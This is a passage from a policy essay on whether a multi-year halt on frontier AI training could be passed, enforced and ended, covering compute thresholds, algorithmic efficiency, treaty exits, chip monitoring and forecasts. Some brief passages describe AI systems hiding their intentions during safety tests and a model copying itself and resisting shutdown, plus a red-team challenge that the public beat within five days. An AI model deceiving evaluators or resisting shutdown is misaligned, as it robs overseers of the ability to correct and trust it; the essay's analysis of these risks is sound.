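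The industry would also lose some of the people who might defend it. Researchers would take other jobs, and students would avoid a field with no future. Heninger argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes such a cluster, the cluster usually doesn't move to another country. He gives the example of Bell Labs, which invented the transistor. Its research community fragmented after an antitrust case broke up its parent company in the 1980s. AI companies would probably decline more slowly, because they could survive on sales of existing models and keep paying lobbyists.

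Officials would also risk more blame by lifting a halt than by keeping it. If a disaster followed, everyone would know who had lifted the halt, but nobody could identify the patients whom a better model would have cured had the halt ended.

Matthew Barnett thinks a halt would become more frightening to lift the longer it lasted. Chips and methods would probably keep improving during the halt, and developers could use all of that progress at once when it ended, so capabilities might jump almost overnight. Governments that foresaw the jump might extend the halt repeatedly or loosen it very slowly. He cites Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months and became part of a permanent phase-out.

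Other pauses have ended without much trouble. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in 2017 after officials had written a new review process. The officials could do that work themselves, but nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe.

### What would wear a halt down

Economic pressure to end a halt would probably be strongest in the first few years. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) points out that investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Barnett who proposed the ten-year standard.) A halt would disappoint these investors all at once. If a recession followed, opponents would blame the halt, whether or not it was the cause. Once investors had written off their losses, they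 would have less reason to keep fighting the halt.

Elections would be a recurring threat. A halt that began in 2029 would face presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and because of term limits, it would need the support of at least two presidents to last ten years. A hostile president could end the halt even if Congress didn't repeal the law. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the president could do this by appointing a secretary of artificial intelligence who kept the compute threshold too high, or by cutting the number of inspectors, which fewer voters would notice.

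A treaty could end faster than a law. Many arms treaties let a country leave at a few months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002, although the treaty had no end date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty, because the fastest-built frontier data center so far took about that long. If a country learned that an outsider was catching up, it could then leave in time to stay ahead. But even a treaty with no end date might then collapse within four months of a country giving notice.

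Countries could also stay in the treaty and cheat. Peter Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top AI researchers for a secret program without anyone noticing, because there are so few of them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons program. Even if nobody had cheated, a government that refused to open its military data centers couldn't prove that they weren't being used for banned work, and suspicious rivals might start secret projects in response.

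Some of this damage is easier to repair than the rest. Peter Barnett considers company lobbying, refusal of inspections and weak enforcement reversible. He considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse, and better algorithms and dangerous trained models almost impossible to reverse. A new president can rehire inspectors, but researchers would still know the methods they had learned. The weights of a leading open model, the numbers that training produces, take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. There is also no known way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

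### How a fixed threshold weakens

A limit on training compute gets weaker every year because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations now will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that *g* is between roughly 2 and 6. The table starts with a model that needs 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. It also gives the training time on 16 H100 chips, the most that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities.

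| Yearly improvement in methods | Operations needed after 5 years | Operations needed after 10 years | Time on 16 H100s after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.1 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 4 weeks |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^17 | Less than a day |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. At that rate, training the model would take about 19 years at the start of the halt. After five years of threefold annual improvement, a small company could train it on those chips in a month, using equipment not subject to inspection.

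Nobody knows the rate precisely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured how much models improved each year at fixed compute, and its highest estimate was 16 times its lowest. Peter Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. At 60, the 16 chips could train the model in under a second after five years, so that rate can hardly continue for long.

A fixed threshold would also let companies that obeyed it build better models every year. The largest training runs have probably already passed 10^26 operations. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run just below the 10^25 limit would, after about two years, produce as good a model as 10^26 operations do today. After five years, it would match a run of 2.4 × 10^27 operations today.

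A fixed limit on training compute would delay AGI longer if AGI was further away when the limit took effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. Methods improve threefold a year, so the combined gain is fifteenfold, and a fixed limit would leave only the gain from methods. Suppose the largest runs used 10^26 operations when the 10^25 limit took effect, and AGI would otherwise have arrived four years later. At these rates, developers would need about twelve years to reach it, a delay of eight years. If AGI had been eight years away, the delay would be about fourteen years. A fixed limit would therefore meet Matthew Barnett's ten-year standard only if AGI had been more than about five and a half years away. This assumes that AGI depends only on compute and methods, and that both trends would have continued.

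Repeatedly lowering the threshold, as the Sanders and Casar bill requires, could hold capability constant, but each reduction would give more people a reason to oppose the law. To offset threefold improvement each year, the secretary would have to divide the threshold by 243 over five years, from 10^25 operations to about 4 × 10^22. The higher limit affects a few very large companies, but the lower one would also affect universities and startups.

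Models that are already public are another problem, because developers can improve them with further training that takes much less compute. The draft treaty would prohibit more than 10^23 operations of such training on older models, but that limit would also have to fall over time.

### Would a halt slow the research too?

All these rates come from a period when the industry had more money and chips each year. Heninger expects progress in algorithms to slow dramatically during a long halt, as investors and researchers move to other industries.

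Some experimental evidence supports this. An earlier study estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Combining their experiments with published estimates, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

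They attribute most of the rest to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Its advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute. It was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. If a halt kept training runs small, developers would gain much less from discoveries like this.

A hundredfold gain over those eleven years is only about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the number of operations needed for a given model would take about 17 years to fall from 10^25 to 10^22, the draft treaty's lower threshold. At a threefold gain each year, it would take about six years, well within a halt that is supposed to last more than ten.

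However, Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards, and extrapolated from there. They also studied only pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers have since made large gains in later stages of training.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) is more pessimistic about slowing research by limiting compute. He listed 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. About half could have been developed with only eight H100s. Nine needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

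The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations on eight older chips, so even the draft treaty's lower threshold would have allowed them. Researchers under a halt could probably still make a similar discovery, but they couldn't confirm how well it worked at full size. That would slow them down and might leave some dangerous ideas unused until the halt ended or somebody cheated.

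These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the research used more computing power than they show. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully and look for improvements that suited small models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that developers can also improve a small model without crossing a threshold by training it on the outputs of a larger one.

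A halt would probably slow the gains in efficiency, but limiting compute alone seems unlikely to stop them, so the draft treaty also restricts research. Those restrictions would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves, because inspectors can interview a few thousand scientists but not every copy of a program.

### Ordinary regulation or worldwide policing?

Matthew Barnett has argued that a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He starts from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, which suggests developers might eventually be able to train human-level AI with 10^24 operations. In 2023 that much compute cost about $1 million. If recent trends roughly continued, with training methods becoming three times as efficient each year and chips giving 1.3 times as much computing per dollar, a model that cost $1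 million to train would cost about $1,100 five years later.

He doubts that governments could keep chip prices high for long enough to matter. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a worldwide ban made chips ten times as expensive, progress in hardware might undo the increase within a decade. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. He notes that governments haven't managed to get rid of tax havens, and building AGI would bring a much greater reward than running one. Enforcing the ban would eventually require monitoring nearly everyone who owned a computer and stopping researchers from publishing their ideas.

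Heninger replies with a thought experiment about American nuclear power. Someone told in 1978 that the industry was about to stall for decades might have guessed that the cause would be a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state. In his account, ordinary regulation was enough, and the rest of society carried on. He thinks AI could stall the same way. The United States could still enforce a halt against researchers who moved abroad, since it claims wide legal powers over people in other countries. Swiss police, for example, arrested officials of FIFA, the world soccer body, at the request of American prosecutors.

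Matthew Barnett and Heninger disagree mainly about what AGI will cost. Barnett assumes that the cost will keep falling until a small group can afford it, with or without the large AI companies. Heninger assumes that AGI will remain a big project that needs capital, talent and the prospect of profit, and that the cost will fall much more slowly once these are gone. Ordinary regulators can deal with a few companies that need billions of dollars, but not with a million people who each need $1,100.

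Heninger and Matthew Barnett also have different periods in mind. Most of Heninger's precedents have lasted about 50 years, and he thinks they are useful evidence about a 100-year pause but much weaker evidence about a 1,000-year one. He doubts that a police state would help sustain a 1,000-year pause, because no institution survives that long unless each generation persuades the next to keep it. Barnett accepts that strict regulation could hold AI back for some decades.

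Heninger seems more likely to be right about a halt of ten or twenty years, provided that governments restrict research and efficiency improves at roughly the slower rate. If efficiency improved at the threefold rate, inspectors would have to start looking for very small groups of chips within a decade. People who had supported inspections of data centers might not support extending them to home gaming computers.

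### Who decides that the danger has passed?

A halt that survived all this would still need a way to end. Finke looked at the terms of major treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when the treaty should end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly deal with countries that want to leave early. Negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore have little to copy. The main choices are a date, a safety test and agreement among experts:

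| Exit condition | If nobody can agree whether AI is safe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A date | The halt ends unless governments renew it | It may end while the danger remains |
| A safety test | The halt continues | A test may be too easy to pass or impossible |
| Expert consensus | The halt continues | A few dissenters may be able to block it |

A halt could be set to end on a fixed date, as many treaties have been. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, for instance, ran for 15 years and allowed five-year extensions. Everyone can tell when a date has arrived, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safer. Developers who expected the halt to expire could spend the last year preparing to restart, and would lobby hard against renewal.

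Finke thinks that tying the end of a halt to progress in safety could track the danger more accurately than setting a date, but no treaty has used such conditions successfully. In one project he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had relied on the first result would have lifted a halt too early.

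Requiring proof of safety before development resumes is a natural condition for a pause, and the one most likely to turn it into a ban. Tests can't easily show whether a model that behaved well was hiding its intentions, which is one of the main fears of those who advocate a halt. Matthew Barnett doubts that developers could meet a standard of proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Some researchers hope to build AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, but many developers consider that unachievable.

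The halt might also prevent researchers from collecting the evidence needed to end it, because they can't test a more capable model if nobody may train one. An exception for tests, like the one in the American ban on supersonic flight, would be much riskier for AI, because a test might cause the disaster the halt is meant to prevent.

**Expert consensus.** A council of experts could weigh different kinds of evidence without needing a single decisive test. But experts disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is, and governments would disagree about which experts to appoint. A council that decided by majority vote could at least reach a decision. The "broad scientific consensus" that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for might never form, because a respected minority could always ask for more evidence. Politicians could also get a consensus too quickly by replacing experts who disagreed.

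Finke recommends combining these approaches. The treaty would last five years, while a new organization worked out conditions for loosening the limits. If countries couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end, so without agreement it would need repeated extensions to last more than a decade. If they did agree, the halt would presumably continue until someone met the conditions, and the problem of certifying safety would return.

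### The fear that a halt would never end

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously oppose a halt because they think it might outlast its purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in the most detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His 2014 book on superintelligence did much to spread fear of it, but he now emphasizes what people would lose by waiting.

He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might cure aging and reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 60 more years, the highest acceptable risk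 would be 33%.

Waiting can still make sense if researchers use the time to reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year lowers the risk by two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people die that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best delay is only about eight months.

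In Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay depends heavily on the assumptions, rising to 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50% and 13.8 years if it is 80%. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could therefore accept Bostrom's reasoning and still want a halt of more than ten years. Bostrom also leaves out future generations, and acknowledges that people who give them great weight might prefer a much longer delay.

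His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He wants developers to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before they release it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause because researchers will have the real system to study. This is almost the opposite of the draft treaty, which would halt development before AGI.

Bostrom worries that a short pause could become a "de facto permaban." When the planned launch date arrives, leaders may decide to wait a little longer, and then make the same decision next time. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they may always feel that they personally can wait. He thinks competition would normally prevent endless delay, but a single international body with wide discretion might have no competitors.

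He thinks a pause by a leading company is the least likely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. He considers a government moratorium more likely to become permanent, especially if it results from a political movement that has stigmatized superintelligence rather than from a technical judgment. In his view, an international ban with strict enforcement is the most likely to, because development couldn't continue anywhere.

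Strong enforcement would reassure people who fear that China will cheat, but it would alarm people who fear that the halt will never end. This makes it harder to build a coalition for a lasting halt. A fixed end date might win over some of the people who fear an endless halt, but it would also give opponents a good chance to end the halt when the date came.

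## Would more years without AGI make a ban easier or harder?

A government that rejects a halt today could still adopt one in 2030 or 2035 if nobody has built AGI by then. The extra years would give campaigners more chances to win, but chips and training methods would also have more time to spread. Whether the delay makes a ban easier or harder overall depends partly on why AGI is late.

### Three ways to reach 2035 without AGI

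Progress could stall for technical reasons. Developers would spend more on each new model and find it barely better than the last, and people would gradually stop expecting superintelligence. The companies would have disappointed their investors and have less money for lobbying, so a ban would meet weaker opposition. But it would also seem pointless to many people. Governments do sometimes prohibit things nobody has done yet, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Even so, a ban passed during a stall might not meet Matthew Barnett's ten-year standard, since developers would be making little progress anyway.

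Developers might instead know how to build better models but lack the chips, electricity or money. A war over Taiwan, for example, could cut off most of the supply of advanced chips. Fear of AI would probably last longer than in a technical stall, because progress could restart as soon as the shortage ended. AI would also be expensive, so fewer people would have come to rely on it. But the companies would ask for help, and a government that considered AI vital to defense might put its own money into the industry by giving them subsidies and power plants.

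AI could also keep improving and disrupt a great deal of work without becoming AGI. Matthew Barnett's definition of AGI requires AI that can do nearly all intellectual labor for less than $25 an hour, so AI could eliminate millions of jobs without meeting it. People would have more reason to fear AI, but they would also lose more by stopping it, and AI companies might be the richest in history. Of the three scenarios, this one is closest to what has happened since 2023.

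| Why AGI is absent in 2035 | Fear of AI | Benefits of further progress | Industry power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical stall | Probably lower | Seem small | Weaker |
| Shortage of chips, power or money | Mixed | Seem large but out of reach | Weaker, unless governments step in |
| Steady improvement | Higher, especially about jobs | Large and familiar | Much stronger |

AGI might also be late because governments had already restricted it, but campaigners would then be defending a halt that already existed.

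### How time could help

Americans will elect a president in 2028 and 2032, and a new House four times before the end of 2034. Supporters of a ban might need to pass it only once, since the Senate rules that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. There will probably be more incidents as companies give AI more work to do without supervision, and each one gives campaigners another chance to push a bill they have already drafted while people are frightened.

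Fear of superintelligence could also keep spreading. Roussel and colleagues point out that it moved from the fringe to the political mainstream in less than three years, and they think a moratorium may be closer than people assume. But attention can fade quickly after such a fast rise.

Job losses would build up more slowly. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, competition from its factories eliminated perhaps 2 million American jobs in about a decade. Politicians mostly tolerated this until Trump campaigned against it in 2016. He imposed large tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, and President Biden, who had criticized them, kept most of them. So a grievance can take more than fifteen years to lead to a restriction, and the restriction can outlast the president who introduced it.

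However, tariffs were at least supposed to bring factories back. A ban on frontier training would leave existing models in use, so it wouldn't return anyone's job and could only prevent the next round of losses. People who had already lost their jobs might prefer a tax on AI companies to fund an income for them.

Investors could lose patience as well, especially if technical progress stalled. Companies that couldn't raise money would have fewer lobbyists and less to offer politicians. But a crash in investment could make a ban harder to enforce. Bankrupt companies sell their equipment to whoever will pay, as cryptocurrency miners did with their graphics cards in 2022, and inspectors would find thousands of small owners harder to watch than a few large ones.

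### Waiting for a new generation

Public opinion would change very slowly if it depended on worried young people replacing more relaxed older ones. In nine years, about 15% of American adults will be people who turned 18 during that time, replacing older people who died. If the incoming group is 10 points more worried than the outgoing one and nobody else changes their mind, the total moves by 0.15 × 10, or 1.5 points, which is less than the margin of error of most polls.

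The share of newcomers who are worried would have to be 67 points higher than among the people they replaced to raise the overall share of worried adults by 10 points in nine years. Over twenty years, in which about a third of adults might change, a 10-point gap would add about 3 points. The share of Americans who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the adult population had barely changed.

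Polls conflict on whether younger or older people worry more about AI, so generational change could raise or lower support for a ban. Young people also vote less than older people, so generational change would affect elections even less than it affects opinion. A large change in opinion over the next decade would have to come mostly from people who are already adults.

### Time to prepare inspections

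Engineers could use the extra years to build the inspection tools that an agreement with China would need. Scher and Thiergart rated a tool as moderately feasible if it needed some new technology but could probably be developed in a year by fewer than 200 experts. Tools built into new chips take much longer to become useful, because those chips must first make up a large share of the world's computing power.

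Suppose that every AI chip made from the start of 2028 had to report its location, and that the world's total computing power doubled each year. Older chips would provide half of the total after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. By 2031, the rule would cover seven-eighths of all computing power, so governments that agreed to a ban then would know much more about where the chips were than they do now.

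But Scher and Thiergart assume in their estimates that governments are as determined as the United States was after September 11, and they call their assumptions very optimistic. If governments spent the next nine years talking and paid for none of this research, inspectors would be about as badly equipped in 2035 as they are today.

Better tools could also make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Either country can secretly restart development, and the other needs enough time to notice and respond. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted while the leader stayed paused. This is longer than its six-month lag because about 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

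The agreement weakens because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that waits two years before cheating needs only 5.7 months to catch up. Monitoring is worth its cost only while the leader would have at least 6.9 months to respond, and after 18.9 months of the pause it would have less. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start.

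In the model, waiting can also make an agreement harder to sustain. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. That is less than 6.9 months, so the agreement would fail at once if nothing else changed. If China builds enough of its own chips by 2035, a pause that began then would need much cheaper or more effective monitoring than one that began today.

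Gan describes these numbers as illustrative, and they start from AI that can already automate machine learning engineering. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, which is nearly twice as long as even the 31.8-month agreement. An agreement that also limited chip production should last longer, since its members would have less new computing power to cheat with. An unplanned chip shortage could have the same effect.

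### How governments could lose the ability to stop

The most thorough case against waiting is *The Closing Window*, in which Peter Barnett asks whether governments could still halt AI if they decided to in the future. He identifies 15 ways they could lose that ability and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| What changes | How it would weaken a ban | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | | |
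| Existing chips spread | Smugglers and governments hide them from inspectors | Difficult |
| Chip production spreads | Too many factories to watch | Difficult |
| Owners defeat monitoring | Inspectors can't tell what chips are doing | Possible |
| **Limits on training** | | |
| Training across many sites | Each site looks too small to matter | Difficult |
| Better algorithms | Dangerous models need less compute than the limit | Almost impossible |
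| New kinds of AI | Limits on training compute stop being relevant | Almost impossible |
| Research limits fail | Researchers move abroad or work in secret | Difficult |
| **Dangerous models** | | |
| Someone builds one | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases one | People can run it on a few chips | Almost impossible |
| One operates by itself | It copies itself and resists shutdown | Almost impossible |
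| **Politics** | | |
| Society depends on AI | Stopping seems too costly | Difficult |
| AI companies gain influence | They lobby and may use AI for propaganda | Possible |
| Countries refuse inspections | Rivals can't trust one another | Possible |
| Nobody enforces the rules | Cheating has no consequences | Possible |
| Geopolitics changes | War or new AI powers prevent a deal | Difficult |

He considers five changes almost impossible to reverse, and all five are technical. Of the four he considers reversible, three are political. If he is right, winning over voters in 2034 might be too late.

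Many of these changes would also make the others worse. Untracked chips are more dangerous once developers can train a model across many small sites, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips they need. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of small groups of chips, having internet providers look for the traffic that training across sites creates, or lowering the number of chips that anyone may own without inspection. Each response would affect more people and weaken political support for the ban. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if present trends continued, at which point watching data centers would no longer be enough.

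Failed monitoring could be particularly unpopular. If a government couldn't trust the devices monitoring its rival's chips, the two sides might have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. People would then lose the AI they already use, which the draft treaty is meant to avoid.

The effect of dependence on AI is harder to judge. A ban that left existing models running wouldn't take much away from a hospital or a small business at first. Armies and banks might still object, because they would want newer models to defend themselves against anyone who broke the ban. By 2035, a country might also have planned its budget around growth it expected from better AI. Investors would have more money at stake after every good year for the industry.

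The damage would depend on why AGI was late. In a technical stall, algorithms would improve slowly, although companies might keep selling chips to new buyers. In a shortage, fewer chips would spread. If AI kept improving, nearly every problem in the table could get worse at once. Someone might even build a model that could automate AI research but not do most other work. It wouldn't be AGI, but Barnett would count it as dangerous because it could help build a more dangerous one.

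Barnett works for an organization that wants a halt, and his ratings are judgments without dates or probabilities. He admits that there are no clear points of no return, so it will be hard to check in 2030 whether he was right. Some of his evidence is fairly reassuring. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers, and new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. If the chip industry is still concentrated in 2035, inspectors would have a good place to start.

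His proposals would be much easier to adopt than a ban. Governments could encourage small companies to rent computing power from large data centers instead of buying chips. They could also require new chips to report their location and developers to disclose what their models can do. A politician who rejects a halt could support all of these measures as a precaution. If governments adopted them soon, the extra years would set back supporters of a ban much less.

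### Do failed warnings discredit a cause?

By 2035, some well-known warnings about AI could look foolish. In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI outwits world leaders and destroys humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that he had pushed back his timeline. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears that such predictions will leave people unwilling to listen when AGI does arrive.

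Another decade without AGI would prove fewer experts wrong than it might seem. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in the first post of her Substack newsletter that human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold prediction. In 2016, one writer took 8,500 words to defend the view that advanced AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Someone who holds that view now wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't arrive by then. But most voters won't remember whether an expert gave a probability or a date.

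A small test of this came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people found it disappointing. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong," according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He argued that five American companies were competing closely, whereas the pessimists had expected one model to race ahead (Fortune, 2025). Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* replied that GPT-5 fitted the existing trend in AI progress almost perfectly, but predicted that policymakers would now see less need to prepare for powerful AI. By December, talk of imminent AGI was out of fashion, according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*.

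The public seems to have paid little attention to the disappointment over GPT-5. Two months after the model came out, the Statement on Superintelligence began to collect signatures, eventually a large number, and Pew's measure of concern hardly changed. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the introduction to a set of interviews in MIT Technology Review, describes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other experts as still worried. The disappointment probably did most to reassure officials who already disliked regulation. But it lasted less than a year, and ten years of disappointment could have a much larger effect.

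Research on natural disasters is mixed on whether false alarms make people complacent. About 75% of American tornado warnings aren't followed by a tornado. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the Southeast, disputes earlier findings that these false alarms cause complacency. But tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed more people in places with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, after allowing for other differences. The deaths are probably better evidence than the surveys, because people may not accurately describe what they would do in a storm.

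People can also get used to a warning that is still true. In *The Environmentalist who Cried Drought* (Joireman, Posey et al., 2009), groups of five played a game in which they took from a shared resource without knowing how much was left. After the 12th round, the researchers warned them that it was nearly gone. Players took less, but within three rounds they were taking as much as before. A game that lasts a few minutes is weak evidence about ten years of politics, but the result fits how little public opinion moved after the Hugging Face attack.

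How forecasters phrase a warning seems to affect how much people trust them. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* says people lose confidence fastest when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and that discussing uncertainty openly can protect a forecaster's credibility. In 1976, authorities evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, but the disaster they feared never came. Later reviewers still thought the evacuation was justified. The failure to evacuate people near Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, where about 23,000 died in 1985, has drawn lasting criticism.

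Campaigners who say that AI has a serious chance of causing a catastrophe should therefore lose less credibility than those who predict one by a particular year. But nobody has seen a superintelligence escape, as people have seen volcanoes erupt, so these campaigners would have no accurate warnings to make up for the false ones.

Failed predictions in other fields are a better guide here than earlier slumps in AI. British and American funders cut AI research in the 1970s, and the field lost much of its money again in the late 1980s after companies had promised too much, but few people used AI then and pollsters rarely asked about it. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. They didn't, but the environmental movement still won many of its most important American laws in that decade. In the 2000s,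 other writers predicted that world oil production was about to peak, and they lost most of their audience when American shale oil production surged.

Environmentalists could point to smog and polluted rivers, while the peak oil campaign depended on one prediction. A movement against AI would probably resemble the environmental one if AI kept improving, because it could point to job losses and cyberattacks. If technical progress stalled, the movement might have little left to point to once the predicted dates for AGI had passed.

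Failed warnings also do less damage once a rule exists. Europe's restriction on GM crops survived without evidence of illness, and China kept its one-child policy until 2015, long after its food supply had improved. But public opinion can return to its earlier level even without a failed prediction. In Gallup's polls, support for nuclear power fell from 62% of Americans in 2010 to 44% in 2016, then rose to 61% by 2025. A campaign that waits for more public support could therefore miss its best chance.

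### What to look for in 2030

More years without AGI would probably make a ban easier to pass if AI kept improving and harming people, and harder to pass if progress stalled. They would make it harder to enforce in nearly every case, unless governments prepared in advance. Several facts that anyone could check in 2030 would help to show which effect was larger:

| What to check in 2030 | Time is helping a ban if | Time is hurting a ban if |
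|---|---|---|
| Voters' priorities | At least 10% name AI as their top issue | The figure is still 1% or 2% after more incidents |
| Workers' demands | Unions campaign to stop new models | Unions mostly negotiate pay and retraining |
| Reaction to incidents | Each one brings a ban more sponsors from both parties | Each one gets less coverage and a narrower bill |
| Inspections | American and Chinese inspectors have tried them in each other's data centers | The two governments still can't agree on a method |
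| Chips | Most new ones report their location | Large numbers are in places nobody tracks |
| Cost of training | Matching a 2026 frontier model still takes a large data center | A small company can do it with a few chips |
| Open models | They are years behind the best ones | They are a few months behind |

The 10% figure is somewhat arbitrary, but it would put AI far above its level in the 2026 midterms. The top three rows are about whether a ban could pass and the others are mostly about whether it would work, so the answers could easily conflict. For example, Congress might pass a popular ban that inspectors couldn't enforce.

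The technical facts would be a more reliable guide to the following decade than voters' priorities, which can change within weeks of a disaster. Low interest in 2030 therefore wouldn't rule out a ban in 2032. But if millions of untracked chips had spread around the world by 2030, governments would probably still be looking for them years later.

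## How likely is a lasting ban, and what changes if AGI has not arrived by 2035?

Nobody seems to have published a probability that governments will adopt a lasting ban if AGI hasn't arrived by 2035. People have estimated the chance of a long halt without that condition, and forecasting sites have asked about treaties and moratoriums. In a simple model with invented numbers, the chance of a ban rises from 20% today to 34% after nine years with neither AGI nor a ban, even though attitudes to AI stay the same.

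### Two estimates by individuals

Matthew Barnett's 2023 estimate of 10% to 50% comes closest to the question because it uses the ten-year standard. He gave no deadline and no calculation, and his range runs from unlikely to as likely as not. Part of his reasoning was that public attention to AI's risks would grow as the systems became more impressive, until it exceeded attention to climate change and inflation. In 2026, American voters rated AI slightly above climate as an election issue but far below the economy.

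In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gave a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree to a well-designed pause before AI passed a "point of no return," after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. A well-designed pause, as he defined it, would satisfy both governments and most people who work on AI safety.

He put the chance of such a pause at only 15% if the United States had decided it wanted one and opened talks at once. China has a reputation in Washington for being a bad negotiating partner, and he expected the Trump administration to mishandle the talks. The 40% estimate is higher because it allows time for a new president and for warning shots. He put the chance of a warning shot as frightening as September 11 at 50%.

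Alexander thinks China has a reason to agree because it is behind, so almost any delay helps it. But in Roussel and colleagues' model of the race, the country that is behind has the most to gain from cutting corners, which would give China a reason to refuse. Alexander's argument is stronger if China expects to catch up during the pause, but that prospect might also lead American officials to refuse one.

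His 40% refers to an agreed slow rate of training, with time to test each generation of models, rather than a ban. He is less optimistic about a complete stop because small groups elsewhere could eventually race ahead. He thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years, which would easily meet Barnett's standard if the pause started before AGI. But it might start afterwards, since he gives even odds that the point of no return will come more than ten years after AGI.

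In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that forecasters should assign more probability to ordinary regulation stalling AI, but he doesn't say how much more.

### What forecasting sites say

Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by its users, while Manifold uses the prices of play-money bets as probabilities. Two Metaculus questions, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) and *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, concern nearly the same event. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* covers something closer to a ban, and its *AI Singularity (props)* includes a bet on a near-term agreement.

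| Event | Date of forecast | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
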